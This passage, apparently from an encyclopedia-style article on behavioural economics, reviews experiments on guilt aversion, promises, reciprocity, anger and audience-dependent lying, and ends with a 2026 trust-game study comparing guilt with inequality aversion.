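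Dictators did give more with the reliable device, and most of the effect came from those who had made a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that slightly less than half of the participants were unaffected by guilt. However, each dictator made a choice for each device before learning which one applied, and seeing the two cases together may have suggested to some of them that their choices ought to differ.

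Ederer and Stremitzer propose that people care about another person's expectations only if their own promise supports those expectations. This "conditional guilt aversion" would explain why expectations had no effect in Ellingsen and colleagues' experiments, where nobody made promises, or when Vanberg's dictators faced a recipient who had received a promise from somebody else. It also means that the taxi driver's expectation might not matter to Tipper unless she had done something to encourage it.

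Di Bartolomeo and colleagues varied both the promise and the expectation in an experiment with 192 students in Rome. They used Vanberg's game, but made the chance of switching partners either 25 or 75 percent and announced it after the students had exchanged messages. Comparing dictators who made a promise and kept the same partner under the two probabilities isolates the effect of expectations, while comparing dictators with old and new partners under the same probability isolates the effect of the promise.

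The announcement changed expectations as intended. Recipients with a promise put the chance of Roll at 0.74 on average when a switch was unlikely and 0.55 when it was likely. For recipients without a promise, the averages were 0.42 and 0.41. If the first two figures are weighted averages of expectations about the original partner, who had made the promise, and a new one, recipients put the chance of Roll at about 0.84 for the original partner and about 0.46 for the new one. So recipients seem to have thought that people feel bound mainly by their own promises.

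A person can dislike both breaking promises and disappointing people, so the two explanations are compatible. In their 2020 survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg described the debate as ongoing, with some studies supporting each explanation.

### Tests of reciprocity and anger

Reciprocity theory predicts that promises make second movers less likely to return trust, because trusting is less kind when the first mover expects it to be returned. Charness and Dufwenberg found that promises made second movers more likely to return it, so reciprocity can't explain why promises work, although it may still matter in other situations.

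In a 2010 study, Geert Dhaene and Jan Bouckaert were the first to test reciprocity theory by asking players for the beliefs it depends on. They included beliefs about what would happen after particular moves, because in the theory players reassess each other's kindness as the game goes on. Battigalli and Dufwenberg conclude from this and similar studies that many people, but not all, behave as the theory predicts.

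Experimenters can test the theory of anger by changing when people decide. They often ask participants to say in advance how they would respond to each possible offer, and then carry out the response to the offer that is made. Someone who rejects greedy offers because they dislike inequality should give the same answers in advance as on the spot. But anger depends on frustration, and imagining a greedy offer is probably less frustrating than getting one. In an experiment by Chiara Aina, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Astrid Gamba, responders rejected greedy offers more often when they decided after receiving them, which is hard to explain by a dislike of inequality alone.

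Emil Persson's 2018 experiment used chance events to set people's expectations, so there was no need to ask what they were. The results did not support the simplest version of the theory, in which frustrated people are willing to hurt anyone, but they are not evidence against the versions in which people direct their anger at someone they blame.

### Lies that depend on the audience

When Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi ran the private die-roll game described earlier, 35 percent of participants reported a 5, the most profitable number, 25 percent reported a 4, and smaller shares reported the lower numbers. If everyone had been honest, about 17 percent would have reported each number. At least 8 percent of participants must therefore have falsely reported a 4, although a 5 would have paid more.

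A desire to seem honest would explain these partial lies, since a 5 looks more suspicious than a 4. A private dislike of big lies could also explain them, and it can be modeled with ordinary utility, which doesn't depend on beliefs. If each further step from the truth feels worse than the one before, someone who rolled a 2 may be willing to say 4 but not 5.

The two explanations make different predictions if the audience can see the roll. A private dislike of big lies would still produce partial lies. But people who care about suspicion can no longer reduce it by choosing a less suspicious number, and the model of perceived cheating predicts that they will either tell the truth or claim the maximum. Uri Gneezy and colleagues ran this version of the experiment in 2018, and people's reports did move towards that pattern.

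This seems to be some of the clearest evidence for belief-dependent utility, because the two versions differed only in what the audience would know. The possible reports and the money were the same in both, and the audience had no choice to make.

Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes tested a related motive in 2006. They offered people a choice between playing a $10 dictator game and leaving with $9. If the dictator left, the other person got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. Someone who cared only about how the money was divided would not leave, because a selfish dictator could keep all $10 and a kinder one could keep $9 and give away $1. A dictator who leaves is paying to prevent the other person from forming a belief.

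### Can beliefs be observed at all?

Some economists object in principle to putting beliefs into utility functions. According to the revealed preference view, economics should explain choices, and beliefs and utilities are only a convenient way to represent those choices. This view implies that experimenters who ask participants about their beliefs aren't measuring anything that exists.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that this view conflicts with introspection, the way people use language, and some experimental evidence. They compare it with behaviourism in psychology, which most psychologists have abandoned. Somebody who holds the view may be more persuaded by the narrower reply that experimenters can change what an audience learns, or how reliable a chance device is, and then look only at what people choose. The die-roll results, for example, don't depend on anyone's description of their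 own beliefs.

The practical problems of measuring beliefs are more serious. Asking people about their beliefs before they choose may remind them of expectations they would otherwise have ignored, while asking afterwards may lead them to give an answer that justifies what they did. Charness and Dufwenberg asked afterwards and used a simple reward instead of a scoring rule, which would have been more precise but harder to explain. Their reward gave nobody a reason to guess below 5 percent or above 95 percent.

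Paying for both choices and guesses creates another problem, because people can use a guess to insure against a bad result. Vanberg avoided this by paying for the choice in one randomly selected round and for the guesses in all the others.

Other kinds of data can supplement stated beliefs. In 2011, Luke Chang and colleagues combined a trust game with brain scans. Afterwards, they showed participants their decisions and asked how guilty they would have felt if they had returned a different amount. The researchers had to ask about hypothetical choices because people who act to avoid guilt may never feel any.

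### Guilt or fairness?

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey lists more than thirty experimental papers on guilt, many of which support the theory, though an experiment can support it without ruling out other motives. The evidence that expectations cause generosity currently looks strongest when the decision-maker has made a promise.

*Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi 2026) compared guilt with a dislike of inequality in an experiment with 128 participants at Bocconi University in Milan. Participants played a trust game in which the second mover shares or takes. In one version, Stringhi doubled the first mover's payoffs. The table gives the first mover's payoff and then the second mover's, in euros.

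| | Original version | First mover's payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| First mover stays out | 4, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Trust, then share | 8, 8 | 16, 8 |
| Trust, then take | 0, 11 | 0, 11 |
| First movers who trusted | 34% | 14% |
| Second movers who shared | 44% | 20% |
| Second movers' average guess about the sharing rate first movers expected | 35% | 20% |

Sharing costs the second mover €3 in both versions. If the first mover expects the same rate of sharing in both, taking disappoints them twice as much in the second version, so a second mover who wants to avoid guilt should share more there. A second mover who dislikes being behind should share less, because sharing in that version leaves the first mover €8 ahead.

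Sharing fell by more than half. Second movers also thought that first movers expected less sharing, but guilt still can't explain the drop. By second movers' guesses, first movers expected an average of €2.80 in the first version (a 35 percent chance of €8) and €3.20 in the second (a 20 percent chance of €16). Taking would therefore have disappointed first movers slightly more in the second version.

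Stringhi also classified the 64 second movers by their behaviour. Twenty-five always took the money, nine behaved as if they disliked inequality, and only one behaved as if averse to guilt. But players in this experiment could not make promises, so it did not test for guilt aversion under the conditions in which Ederer and Stremitzer found it.
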